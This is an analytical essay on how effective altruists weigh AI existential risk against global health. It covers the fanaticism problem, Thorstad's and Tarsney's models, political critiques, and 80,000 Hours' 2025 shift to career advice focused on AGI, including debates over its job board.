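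Effective altruists also reply that the danger from AI is not nearly that improbable. Ord's one in six is an ordinary probability, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. But the objection is about how much a donation changes the risk, which can be tiny even when the risk is large. At the rate in the worked example, $7,600 buys a 1 in 13 billion chance of preventing human extinction, while the same sum given to GiveWell's charities can be expected to save about one person. A voter in a large election also has a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and few people think it irrational to vote, but the voter isn't usually giving up a nearly certain chance to save someone's life.

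Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. A fanatical decision rule always prefers a tiny chance of some sufficiently good outcome to a certain good. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no upper limit on how good outcomes can be. Hayden Wilkinson has nonetheless defended fanaticism, and the reasoning in its favour is hard to fault.

A 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the probability by 0.99 again, and the number of lives by ten, seems to make the gamble better still. After 3,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in ten trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this must hold either that at some step no increase in the number of lives can make up for a slightly lower probability, or that "better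 than" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, and both positions are awkward. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule that ignores very small probabilities without creating problems of its own.

Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on extreme outcomes. He would order each option's possible results from worst to best, cut the same amount of probability off both ends, and increase the cut until the ranking of the options changes. Under pessimistic assumptions, he thinks a cut of 10^-18 or less might be enough to make the existential-risk grant rank below public health. Under optimistic ones, it might take 10^-8 or more. His own theory would let people ignore small probabilities in some cases, but he thinks it probably still requires them to put existential risk first when that has the higher expected value. He adds that other reasonable estimates could reverse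 that conclusion.

Matthews has since written a very different essay, *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Good predictions about AI make small probabilities less central to the case, because they give some reason to trust the same people's larger estimates of the danger. But they don't show how a donor should weigh a one-in-a-billion chance. That problem is also much smaller for anyone who counts only the living, since eight billion lives are far fewer than 10^52.

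### If the danger never passes

The worked example assumed that humanity would last a million years if it avoided extinction now. Thorstad's objection is that people who think the risk is high have little reason to expect this. He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human survival has the same value, v, and each carries the same chance of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

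v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for the ones after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but humanity can expect only five centuries, including this one. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it adds only one point, but the expected future is ten times as long. The gain is half a century in both cases. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century.

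A longtermist might object that it's harder to halve a large risk than a small one, and prefer to compare cuts of a fixed size, such as one percentage point. This makes pessimism look worse, because each percentage point is then worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours doesn't help much. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century, compared with almost 50,000 times for the same proportional cut to a 0.2 per cent risk. Reducing the risk in every future century also helps little, since permanently cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century.

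The argument does work under one assumption, that humanity is living through what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils. On this view, technology has outrun our ability to control it, but if we survive long enough to manage the new technologies, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. That person should do almost anything to survive until Monday. If the danger lasted a year, survival would be so unlikely that it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

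The table applies his results to the worked example, in which $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. The present risk is 20 per cent a century, and a century contains ten billion lives, the same number as in the million-year calculation.

| Future risk | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk | Cost per life in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% a century | 0.1 centuries | $2,000 |
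| Falls to 0.1% after 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries | about $500 |
| Falls to 0.1% after 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries | about $70 |
| Falls to 0.1% after 2 centuries | 16 centuries | $12.50 |
| Falls to 0.01% after 2 centuries | 160 centuries | $1.25 |

On the constant-risk assumption, AI safety still beats GiveWell's $7,600, but by a factor of less than four, and a guess ten times lower would reverse the ranking again. Thorstad's result therefore removes the enormous margin that made the guess unimportant, though it doesn't show that malaria should come first. The future is valuable enough to produce that margin only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete.

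Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting that. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord writes of civilisational virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds little detail about why these should develop or how far they would lower the risk. A fully united world would weigh everyone's interests, not just those of one nation's citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so for them unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important, and he thinks the argument needs a far larger increase.

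Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason in 2020. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, much as rich countries eventually clean up some of their pollution. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption creates the danger, whereas people worried about AI and bioterrorism blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The optimistic result also requires societies to spend the optimal amount on safety, which the people worried about AI and bioterrorism say societies have never done.

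Thorstad does not address Bostrom's suggestion that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the questions this raises are too difficult for one paper. For someone who puts AI first, however, it may be the main reason to expect safety later, since the technology they think makes this century dangerous could also make later centuries safe. Thorstad's mathematics still applies to their view, but his case against the time of perils is incomplete.

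Suppose someone is unsure, and gives a 1 per cent chance to the safest future in the table and a 99 per cent chance to the risk staying at 20 per cent forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as on the constant-risk assumption, and the cost per life in the example falls to about $120. Almost all of the benefit comes from the 1 per cent possibility. Whether that is a good reason to act is a much milder version of the fanaticism question.

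### The case against a singularity

Thorstad also disputes the singularity hypothesis, which is one of the reasons for thinking that AI is so dangerous. It holds that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Harris explains in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* that each improvement leaves the system better equipped to make the next one. According to another summary of Thorstad's paper, the hypothesis is partly why effective altruists have spent so heavily on AI risk.

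In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on unsupported growth assumptions, and that its leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014, fail to answer the sceptic. The outcome depends heavily on these assumptions. If every round of self-improvement makes a system 50 per cent more capable, ten rounds make it almost 58 times as capable. If the gain starts at 50 per cent but halves each round, the system never becomes even two and a half times as capable, however many rounds it completes. We can't tell which of these will happen just from knowing that a system can improve itself. Measurements of how quickly AI research gets easier or harder as AI systems help with it are better evidence than either philosopher's argument.

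A slower process would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, so Thorstad's argument matters to anyone who expects catastrophe to arrive suddenly. But the case for putting AI first doesn't depend on a singularity. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 argument was based on AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. AI systems could become hard to control because they are widespread and somewhat more capable than people at many tasks, even if none became thousands of times more intelligent.

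### Predicting the far future

The calculations so far assume that preventing extinction now makes a difference for as long as humanity would have survived. Tarsney asks what happens if our influence fades with time. There is little evidence that people can predict the consequences of their actions even a century ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within five years, though it remained better than chance. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

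Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health, it would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, based on GiveWell's 2021 estimate of about $3,000 per life saved. It could instead go towards reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. Tarsney deliberately assumes that this achieves very little. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for the next thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

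He then lets the benefit fade. After the first thousand years, events that cancel the benefit occur at a rate r per year. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might evolve and take humanity's place. If people remain on Earth, the expected benefit is roughly

(increase in the chance of survival × value per year) ÷ r

Tarsney puts the value at six billion healthy years per year. The existential-risk grant then beats public health only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event in 83 million years, a condition he considers extremely demanding. If humanity eventually spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the value grows with the volume of space it occupies, and the grant does better whenever r is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. He finds that plausible but far from obvious.

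These thresholds depend heavily on the pessimistic figure for how much safety a million dollars buys. The worked example's guess is half a million times higher, if each million achieves a thousandth of what a billion does. With that guess, the Earth-bound threshold rises to about 0.006 a year, or roughly a 45 per cent chance of a cancelling event every century. So the unpredictability of the far future is a minor problem for someone who accepts the worked example. It is serious only if a million dollars buys very little safety, and in that case the grant would also save almost none of the people alive today.

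Tarsney then argues that nobody should rely on a single value of r or be certain that humanity will stay on Earth. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no more than one in a million. These possibilities are enough to make the existential-risk grant at least 47 times as good as public health, even with his tiny figure for what the money achieves. He thinks this lets longtermism survive the objection, but he worries that it may rely on minuscule probabilities to do so. He also thinks longtermists should perhaps care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

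The Economist raised a similar worry in an editorial that the Hindustan Times republished in 2026 as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It argued that nobody can weigh moral questions involving billions of people now, let alone vast numbers in a future whose population and technologies are unknown. Tarsney's models partly address this by showing which uncertainties matter and how much. But they don't provide the missing numbers, and he describes his own confidence levels as unavoidably subjective.

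His results also favour preventing extinction over reforming institutions. A later government can reverse a reform, or another movement might have achieved it a few decades later anyway, whereas extinction is much harder to reverse. This gives longtermists a reason to work on AI safety before political change. Srinivasan had objected to a similar preference years earlier.

### Politics and structural change

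The philosopher Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She granted that the movement's advice could do good, and set up a regular donation to one of the charities he recommended before she had finished reading. But she complained that the book barely addressed why people are poor and didn't discuss debt, imperialism, the exploitation of labour or the rules of international trade. In her view, effective altruism tries to understand how power works only to align itself with it better.

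Srinivasan thought the method encouraged this. It estimates what one more person or one more dollar would achieve if everyone else carried on as before, so it suits small, separate interventions. To help an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics, MacAskill estimated her chance of becoming an MP at one in thirty and the expected value of her running at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how he would do the same for someone who wanted to become an anti-capitalist revolutionary. The calculation would need a value and a probability for a society unlike any that exists, and many people would have to act together for one person's contribution to matter.

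She also gave the standard reply, that effective altruists are committed to whatever does the most good, so nothing in principle prevents them from supporting a revolution. She offered Friedrich Engels as an example of earning to give, because he worked at a mill in Manchester to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*. Some effective altruists were already campaigning on factory farming and immigration. On the EA Forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called her review some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the community in some time, and encouraged members to learn from it.

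This reply shows that the theory can include politics, but Srinivasan's objection was mainly about how people use it. The case of AI strengthens her objection, because effective altruists can't dismiss political change as too uncertain to calculate when they are willing to put a probability on human extinction by machines that don't yet exist. If they accept rough guesses for AI, they should accept them for tax reform or debt relief. Srinivasan suspected that people tend to get the answers they want from such flexible calculations, and that technology workers like to hear that technology is the most important moral problem. No one can know which cause should take priority until someone makes the political estimates as carefully as the AI ones.

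She had a deeper objection that no estimate could answer. A person should console a bereaved friend because they are a friend, even if a few hours of paid work would fund more good elsewhere. She doubted that people should always judge their actions from an impartial point of view. Most effective altruists would console the friend too, and would reserve impartial reasoning for the money and time they have set aside to help strangers. The argument for putting AI first therefore applies to how people use a charitable budget, and leaves open how large that budget should be.

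### The case without longtermism

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can ignore much of this dispute. Thorstad's and Tarsney's models concern the value of later centuries, and neither reduces the value of saving people alive today, who are the ones in danger if AGI is near. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades means about 80 million expected deaths, as many as lead poisoning causes in about 80 years.

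Singer has moved some way towards this position. He writes in his October 2026 column that he has never been an AI doomsayer and has often criticised some effective altruists for what he sees as excessive attention to extinction. But he now thinks that controlling AI to prevent extremely serious harm, even harm short of extinction, is no longer a long-term question. In a 2024 survey he cites, 61 per cent of about 1,850 effective altruists would have given the movement's resources to relieving the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Someone who expects AGI within a decade could favour relieving present suffering and still put AI first.

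Singer also mentions Bill Gates's warning that AI could cause a billion deaths. Such lesser catastrophes strengthen the case for AI safety if they are more likely than extinction or easier to prevent, though preventing one saves fewer people than preventing extinction. If $1 billion lowered the chance of a billion deaths by 1 in 100,000, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each. To save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's charities do, counting that risk alone, the $1 billion would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 7,600.

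If AGI is near, the timing of funding also matters. A mosquito net saves about as many lives next year as this year, while research on controlling an AI system may be worth nothing once people have lost control of it. This is a reason to fund AI safety soon, provided the research works. A large danger isn't evidence that it does, and without counting future generations, there is no vast number of lives to make up for research that achieves little. A billion dollars would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 61,000 to save more lives than the same money has saved on average through GiveWell's charities, and by more than 1 in 24,000 to beat the $3,000 a life that GiveWell estimated for vitamin A supplements in 2021.

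## What the movement tells people to do with their careers

Most people can give more in working time than in money, and the movement steers people into work on the problems it ranks highest mainly through career advice from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its intended audience as unusually able English-speaking students and professionals, typically between 18 and 45, who are open to thinking impartially about how to do good. It counts itself as part of effective altruism, but its audience is much wider than the movement.

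### From a ranking to a job

80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems, then looks for the work that the highest-ranked ones need most. It ranks the dangers of advanced AI first by a considerable margin. These include AI systems that seek power, small groups that use AI to seize power, and AI-assisted biological weapons. It estimates that only a few thousand people work on these dangers, compared with millions who work on conventional social issues.

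The next factor is personal fit, or how good someone is likely to be at a job. Suppose an average worker does ten times as much good in AI safety as in malaria control. Someone who would be three times as productive in malaria control should still choose AI safety, but someone who would be twenty times as productive should choose malaria control. 80,000 Hours thinks such large differences are unusual, because fit tends to depend on the type of role, and every cause needs people who can manage operations or communications. This reasoning applies much less to a parasitologist than to an accountant.

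Comparative advantage also takes other people's abilities into account. Suppose a charity needs a researcher and an office manager. Ana's work would be worth 8 as the researcher or 9 as the manager, while Ben's would be worth 2 as the researcher or 8 as the manager. The charity gets 11 if Ana manages and Ben does the research, but 16 if they swap. Ana should therefore do the research, even though she is slightly better at managing.

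Advisers also consider career capital, which Existential Hope's *How to build a career that actually changes the world* describes as the skills, connections and credibility that give someone more options to do good later. A junior government job may achieve little in its first year and still be a good choice if it leads to an influential one.

80,000 Hours applies these ideas to individuals through free one-to-one calls with advisers, a job board of openings that staff consider promising, and headhunters who suggest candidates to employers. Four advisers planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, or roughly six a week each, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. In the last quarter of 2025, hiring managers decided to contact 647 people they had not known about until the headhunters found them. The headhunters still miss many good candidates. In a 2026 job advertisement,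 80,000 Hours acknowledged that about half the people eventually hired in its searches had never been in its database.

### From earning to give to direct work

In its early years 80,000 Hours was best known for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It reasoned that someone who takes a charity job often displaces another applicant who would have done it almost as well, while a banker who gives away half their salary might pay for several charity workers nobody would otherwise have hired. Sam Bankman-Fried, who went into finance for this reason, became the best-known example. By 2015 the organisation was telling most readers to look for jobs that tackle a problem directly.

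The growth of very large donors has further weakened the case for earning to give. Twenty thousand people would each have to give $50,000 to match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. A charity with plenty of money may still be unable to find a good researcher or manager.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described the move towards AI on the organisation's podcast in 2026. He said it made a "mini call to action" on AI in 2015 or 2016, after *Superintelligence* was published, OpenAI was founded and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He didn't follow the advice himself because he thought he was better suited to building effective altruism, whose members could later switch to whichever cause proved most pressing. He now almost wishes he had, because many of those who followed it hold senior positions in charities, safety teams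 and governments.

Todd still recommends donating. He has noticed that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and he thinks they should usually give to work on AI too. His example is METR, an organisation that measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. Its staff told him they had about 30 promising projects but only enough people to do one or two in the next quarter. More money would let METR buy computing power and hire engineers who would otherwise earn huge salaries at AI companies.

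### The 2025 change

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other causes. That changed under Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive in January 2024 (80,000 Hours, 2025). On 20 March 2025 he announced on the EA Forum, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the organisation would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

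Bowerman's main reason was that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of his staff would have predicted five years earlier. He also thought that fairly little had been done to reduce the risks, and that there was a chance to influence AGI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. Cody Fenwick, a colleague, added in the comments that the website didn't convey how urgent the staff believed the problem was.

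The evidence for the date included a forecast on Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that an AI system could meet the forecast question's criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge and assembling a complicated model car. None of the tests took days or weeks, or measured whether the system could learn a new job as quickly as a person. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI. He had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. He defined AGI as an AI system that does at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

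The organisation kept its existing articles and podcasts online, but warned that it might promote those on other causes less. Its job board still listed jobs in other causes, but raised its standard for including them. The organisation also went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book, because the text was nearly finished and might bring in new readers. But it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and readers could assume it would publish no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. Staff were to choose topics by how much the work would help make AI go better. Preventing engineered pandemics could qualify, because AI may make them easier to cause.

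The announcement was vague about what would reverse the change. It set "a reasonably high threshold" and gave two examples of relevant evidence: new information about the likely course of AI and about whether the strategy was working. Staff planned to identify warning signs, but the announcement gave no date, benchmark or level of investment.

The two published versions now date AGI differently. The Forum post still has "AGI by 2030", while the version on 80,000 Hours' website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, has "within the next decade". According to a footnote, the website also gave 2030 until January 2026. The organisation still considered that date plausible, but now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gave neither period a probability above one half. According to a strategy page from May 2026, AI will "likely by 2040"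 be able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks, a deliberately cautious date chosen so that the page will not need frequent updates.

Later advice became more urgent again. In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, wrote in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that that year's AI models, including Claude Mythos, had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought a plateau very unlikely. The board still lists jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and building effective altruism.

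The job board also still lists junior jobs in global health and animal welfare, largely because of the career capital they offer. Barnes, who manages the board, hopes that people who take them will later use their skills on AI.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd's rewritten career guide, *80,000 Hours*, came out on 26 May 2026, ten years after the first edition, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. A Hindustan Times review, *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z*, judged it the most original and helpful of three new career books. The publisher's description calls "follow your passion" a platitude. Todd argued in SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) that lasting fulfilment comes from using rare and valuable skills to help others.

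Todd thinks AI is the most important problem to work on, but how someone should prepare depends on how much time is left. He considers three scenarios:

- AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years. The automated researchers then speed up progress, and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly. Shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
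- The current methods stop working well, or become too expensive to scale up, and progress reaches a plateau that could last several decades.

The world will be less prepared if AGI arrives sooner, so one person's work may matter more in that case. But a first-year student might not graduate before 2029. Todd estimates that someone with ten years in government could perhaps help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

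Invented numbers can illustrate how these considerations balance. Suppose AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving before someone could finish several years of training, and the same work is worth ten times as much if it does. Someone who starts now contributes one unit of work in either case. Someone who trains first contributes nothing if AGI comes early. If it comes later, training makes a student ten times as useful but an established professional only twice as useful.

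| | Expected value of starting now | Expected value of training first |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 3.7 | 7 |
| Established professional | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The student should train and the professional should start now, which agrees with Todd's general advice. The student should start now instead if the chance of an early AGI rises above about 47 per cent. For the professional, the threshold is about 9 per cent. Two people with the same forecast can therefore have good reason to make opposite choices. Todd advises most people against acting as though nothing after the next three years matters.

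### The jobs it recommends

People often assume that AI safety needs only programmers and mathematicians. Todd says it also needs lawyers, economists and historians, and that when his colleagues asked organisations what they lacked most, many named operations staff. The main options are:

- Technical research, which includes testing whether AI models are dangerous. METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute do this kind of work.
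- Governance and policy, either inside government or at groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project that campaign for state laws. Government experience is useful even if it has nothing to do with AI.
- Security, such as preventing an AI company's models from leaking, and biosecurity, which needs engineers and people who can build companies.
- Operations, which covers hiring, accounts, offices and events.
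- Communications, including journalism, videos and public campaigns about what AI companies are doing.

80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* suggests that people first look for the AI safety version of their current job. Its writer previously wrote and edited professionally on religion and medieval history, and conversations with an 80,000 Hours adviser in 2023 helped lead to their first full-time job in AI safety. The advice is more cautious for young academics, because switching would probably damage their prospects in their own discipline. Tenured professors can write about AI with much less risk.

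80,000 Hours was directly asking people to change jobs by late 2026. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, published on 30 November, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked readers to make a plan that week and apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She also asked this of people saving children's lives or working to end factory farming, and said it was extremely painful to ask them to stop. Her list of priorities came from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, who recommends influencing AI companies, working on policy that can change quickly, or doing safety research that produces useful results soon. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended.

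### From a student group to a post

In early 2025, the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago started new members on an introductory fellowship, a programme about the movement's ideas. At the end, organisers asked every participant to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. Noah Birnbaum, one of the organisers, expected to stop asking this after the March announcement. An organiser of another group said its programme required participants to have two career conversations with a mentor, using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours.

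If the student chose AI safety, Todd's standard advice would be to read about the field and take an online course, often one from the training organisation BlueDot. She would then talk to people at places where she might work and ask each what she should do over the next three months to have the best chance of being hired. Meanwhile, she would complete a project to show employers, such as a piece of software or a series of articles.

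After that she could apply for jobs or for a second kind of fellowship, which offers three months to two years of training and work experience. In spring 2026 the Generator Residency offered three paid months in Berkeley to people with general skills. Senior staff from the field mentored residents, who worked on projects such as recruitment systems and communications fellowships. For technical research, she could apply to the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), while the Horizon Fellowship places people in the US government. 80,000 Hours has listed both on its job board and considers them particularly promising.

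The hardest step is getting a permanent post. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements that it attributes to its job board. Its records of earlier placements include fellowships, contract work and volunteering as well as jobs, so the number of lasting posts may be smaller. In the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. The typical organisation rated the board 8 out of 10, although weaker applicants had become more common. The student would also need to know how many people had applied, which a count of successful applicants doesn't include.

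Employers' complaints about a shortage of talent can make an applicant's chances look better than they are. Barnes explains in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the detailed knowledge or particular skills a role requires. An organisation may also need more people but have no manager with time to supervise them. Todd advises anyone who gets no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another field.

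Some successful careers have been much less direct. In his book, Todd describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue, but couldn't see how she would have a large impact. She went to the Behavioural Insights Team to work on evidence-based policy, then moved into AI ethics and policy. She later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd uses her as an example of someone who became very interested in a subject by working on it. But she is a single example, and he chose her because she succeeded, so her career is little evidence of how often such moves work.

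### The loss of a general adviser

The most popular reply to the 2025 announcement came from a commenter, Rockwell, who found the new direction valuable but was deeply sad to lose the old 80,000 Hours. It had spent thirteen years building a reputation for advising people on many causes, and no smaller organisation could quickly replace it. She wanted a separate brand for AI. She also argued that if AGI was five years away, the world urgently needed experts in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work, whether or not they believed the forecast.

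Another commenter, zdgroff, who worked full-time on AI, was also disappointed. He pointed out that existential risk was not the top cause of most effective altruists, and that about 30 per cent of them said they would never have joined if the movement had not focused on their top cause. A narrower 80,000 Hours might therefore lose people who would later have moved to AI. Staff shared some of this worry. Chana Messinger expected fewer people to discover effective altruism, but thought the change was worth it overall.

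Fenwick replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one, but it also had to decide how to use its current staff and site. A new brand would have taken time and left the main site giving AI less emphasis than staff thought it deserved. Oscar Howie of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that his organisation would keep promoting the movement's principles without recommending a single cause, and saw opportunities to fill some of the gaps.

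Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the change made the advice more honest, because if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where people should work, it was better to state them than to appear open to every cause. A commenter called Jason answered that a good adviser can hold a strong opinion without steering every client towards it, as many therapists do. He thought 80,000 Hours had never been purely client-centred, but had moved closer to recruitment. Nanda's point explains why an adviser should disclose its opinion, but not how strongly that opinion should shape the advice.

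80,000 Hours now sends people to Probably Good for advice on a broad range of causes and to Animal Advocacy Careers for work on animals. In a separate comment, Barnes recommended other job boards to people who have no strong view about when transformative AI will arrive, because those boards offer more variety. He defended the cuts to his own board partly by noting that about 88 per cent of its users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI. That figure excludes anyone who stopped visiting when the organisation narrowed its focus.

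### A commitment to change back

Some members accepted the new strategy but wanted conditions for ending it. A Forum user called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if short timelines proved wrong. The trigger might be AI investment falling below a stated amount, or AI models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The commitment would reassure people working on other causes that an emergency measure would not become permanent.

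80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs of failure, and it describes itself as willing to change causes if the evidence changes. In January 2026 it revised its date for AGI but kept its strategy. The two were compatible, because AGI in 2033 would still leave little time to prepare. But the revision shows why members wanted a clear test. When an organisation calls an event "plausible" by a certain year, almost nothing that happens before that year can prove the claim wrong, and the organisation can change the year.

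A fixed test would also have drawbacks. AI models might fail a badly chosen benchmark and still be dangerous, or pass it without being able to do much. Arden Koehler, who leads the website team, wrote that it was hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a chosen goal with enough focus, and called this challenge fairly central to effective altruism. A public commitment to review the strategy on a set date and publish the reasons would have avoided most of the problems with a benchmark.

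Some commenters also worried that 80,000 Hours' reputation would suffer if AI stopped improving. Siebe Rozendal thought people often forgot that the organisation would gain a great deal of credit if it turned out to be right. Koehler accepted that a slowdown would hurt its reputation, but said the slowdown would be good news for the world.

### Jobs at OpenAI

In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that 80,000 Hours was sending people to a company that had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise work on existential risk. He wanted similar services to stop listing OpenAI too. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought that case was less clear.

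A talented employee can help a company build more powerful AI sooner, or make the company look more responsible than it is. A competitor may speed up in response. Raemon accepted that some people should take these jobs, but thought they needed more skill and knowledge of the company than a public job board could select for. He also asked 80,000 Hours how it would recognise a job that was labelled as safety work but wasn't. Another critic complained that the listings gave no warning about how OpenAI had treated its employees. Earlier criticism had also covered Anthropic, and the inclusion of some jobs in lobbying or engineering support.

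Barnes agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively, but continued to list some of its safety and security jobs. He thought these jobs could be very valuable even if the people in them had little power within the company. Preventing the theft of a powerful model, for example, makes the world safer whatever one thinks of the company that built it. The listings also linked to an article on the risks of working at AI companies, though Raemon thought this warning was inadequate and partly misleading. 80,000 Hours had previously argued that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers.

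The security example is the strongest part of this defence, because a good security engineer reduces one specific danger without making a model more capable. General engineering jobs are harder to justify this way, because their benefit depends on what the employee does later, while the employee starts contributing to the company's products immediately.

The organisation now asks employees at AI companies to be more combative. Rodriguez wants people to press the companies to slow down "from both the inside and the outside", and writes that employees' voices matter only until AI can do their jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists an October post urging laboratory staff to reconsider whether their current project is their best chance to delay AI systems that improve themselves. Raemon's objection still applies, because employees who want to slow a company down usually have to do useful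 work for it to keep their jobs.

### Staking a career on a forecast

A wrong forecast about AI would do some damage to 80,000 Hours' reputation, but readers who acted on it could lose years of training or a job they valued. The organisation says on its *About* page that it has supported more than 1,000 people in moving to work on AI risk. The danger is greatest for young people, who have less experience to judge the advice by and, as 80,000 Hours notes, are more willing to change careers. Pressure to conform within student groups may increase that danger.

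Todd's main protection against a bad forecast is to recommend skills that are useful in more than one scenario. Someone who learns to manage an organisation or write legislation can work on another problem if AI progress stalls. He also advises planning alternatives to the preferred career and a fallback in case everything goes wrong. These precautions work much better for some choices than for others. A student can easily change direction after taking a summer AI course, but a place at medical school is much harder to recover.

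Rodriguez's advice depends more on the forecast. She thinks people might lose the ability to control AI within 12 to 18 months, and uses Zabel's arithmetic to explain why people should not wait to change jobs. If only a year remains and changing jobs takes three months, someone who starts immediately has nine useful months. Someone who waits another month loses about 11 per cent of that time. If five years remain, the same delay takes up one month out of 57, or less than 2 per cent, so a person could reasonably spend that month finding out whether they would be good at the new job.

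She acknowledges that colleagues who advise people have told her many drop out once they see how much work is involved, and that some of her own lowest moments came from being rejected for jobs in effective altruism. She still asks readers to try, and tells those working on other causes that they can return to them if the world gets through this period. A malaria specialist may be able to go back, but the people who needed help in the meantime will have had to rely on someone else.

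## How effective altruists form beliefs about AI

The forecasts behind this career advice are mostly personal judgements expressed as numbers. Effective altruists defend the practice as a way to think about a danger with no past cases to study.

### Putting numbers on beliefs

Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund, published three of his credences in September 2022. He put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15 per cent chance that people would lose control of it and that humanity would die out or lose much of its potential. Beckstead described these figures as betting odds he considered fair. At 15 per cent, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens would be worth $15 to him, and he would be about as willing to sell it at that price as to buy it. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so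 here the odds only help someone work out how confident they are.

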